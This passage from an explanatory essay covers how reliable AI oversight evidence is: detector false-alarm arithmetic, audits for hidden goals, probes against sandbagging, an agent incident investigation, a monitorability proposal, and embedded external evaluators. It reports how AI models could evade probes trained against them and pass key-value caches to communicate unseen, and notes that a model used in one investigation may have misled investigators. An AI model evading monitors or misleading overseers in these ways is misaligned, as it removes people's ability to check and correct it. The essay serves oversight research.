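| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. There is still a strong reason to use the detector, because it narrows a million cases to about ten thousand and misses only one bad case.

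Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds with this problem in mind, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. About 1.3% of alarms would be real at their selected probe's false-alarm and miss rates on short prompts, assuming the same invented base rate of one in 10,000.

If a second check confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 94 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. Here too the detectors need to make different mistakes, but both tend to wrongly flag harmless questions about cybersecurity. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%, far higher than the rates for ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to the language model. This combination had a lower weighted error than either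 detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

An audit of a single model raises a further difficulty, because nobody knows how common hidden goals are. The inspector can still report how much the result should change the reader's mind:

odds after = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The ratio for the detector above is 99. After an alarm, a manager who had thought the chance of a hidden goal was one in ten (odds of 1 to 9) should raise it to about 92%, and one who had thought it was one in 10,000 should raise it to about 1%. The calculation needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a hit rate alone, like AuditBench's, isn't enough.

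### Whether training has shaped the evidence

Training a model against a detector can make that detector less informative. A developer should therefore state which detectors influenced training, and an inspector should rely most on those that did not.

The rules of the sandbagging game barred the red team from training models against white-box detectors, so the game's fairly encouraging results for probes apply only where developers have also kept the probes out of training. Developers may not always do so. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* expresses interest in finding out whether probe scores could provide a useful training signal, and describes how well probes would hold up against a model that tries to evade them as an open question.

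### What outsiders can check

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much trust in a result depends on access to the model. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from the agents' transcripts and a copy of their message board. They could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and according to OpenAI, neither could its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not replay a decision with one thing changed, and their account of the agents' motives rests mainly on what the agents wrote.

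To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. But OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, although the investigators reported that almost nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They had six days and far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

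Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would give outsiders regular information instead of waiting for an incident. AI companies would do three things:

1. Report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside party would verify the figures, and could do so without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.
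2. Share evidence about how well overseers can monitor these models, for example every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish their findings.
3. Publish a policy on which architectures could hide more reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

Depth reveals little about a design, which makes the proposal practical but also limits depth as a measure. Redwood Research notes that agents could pass each other parts of their key-value caches, which might let them communicate unseen while adding little depth. Interviews can verify depth only if employees know the answer and are willing to give it. The published findings could still have gaps where companies had removed trade secrets.

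A more direct approach is to put outside assessors inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can let outsiders examine that material and publish their conclusions.

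Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR itself found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

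OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo's access is limited to an agreed scope, but it may explain these limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

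OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of the promise. For readers of these assessors' reports, Apollo's right to describe its limits may matter more than the exact level of access, because readers who know what an assessor couldn't examine can avoid taking silence about it as reassurance.
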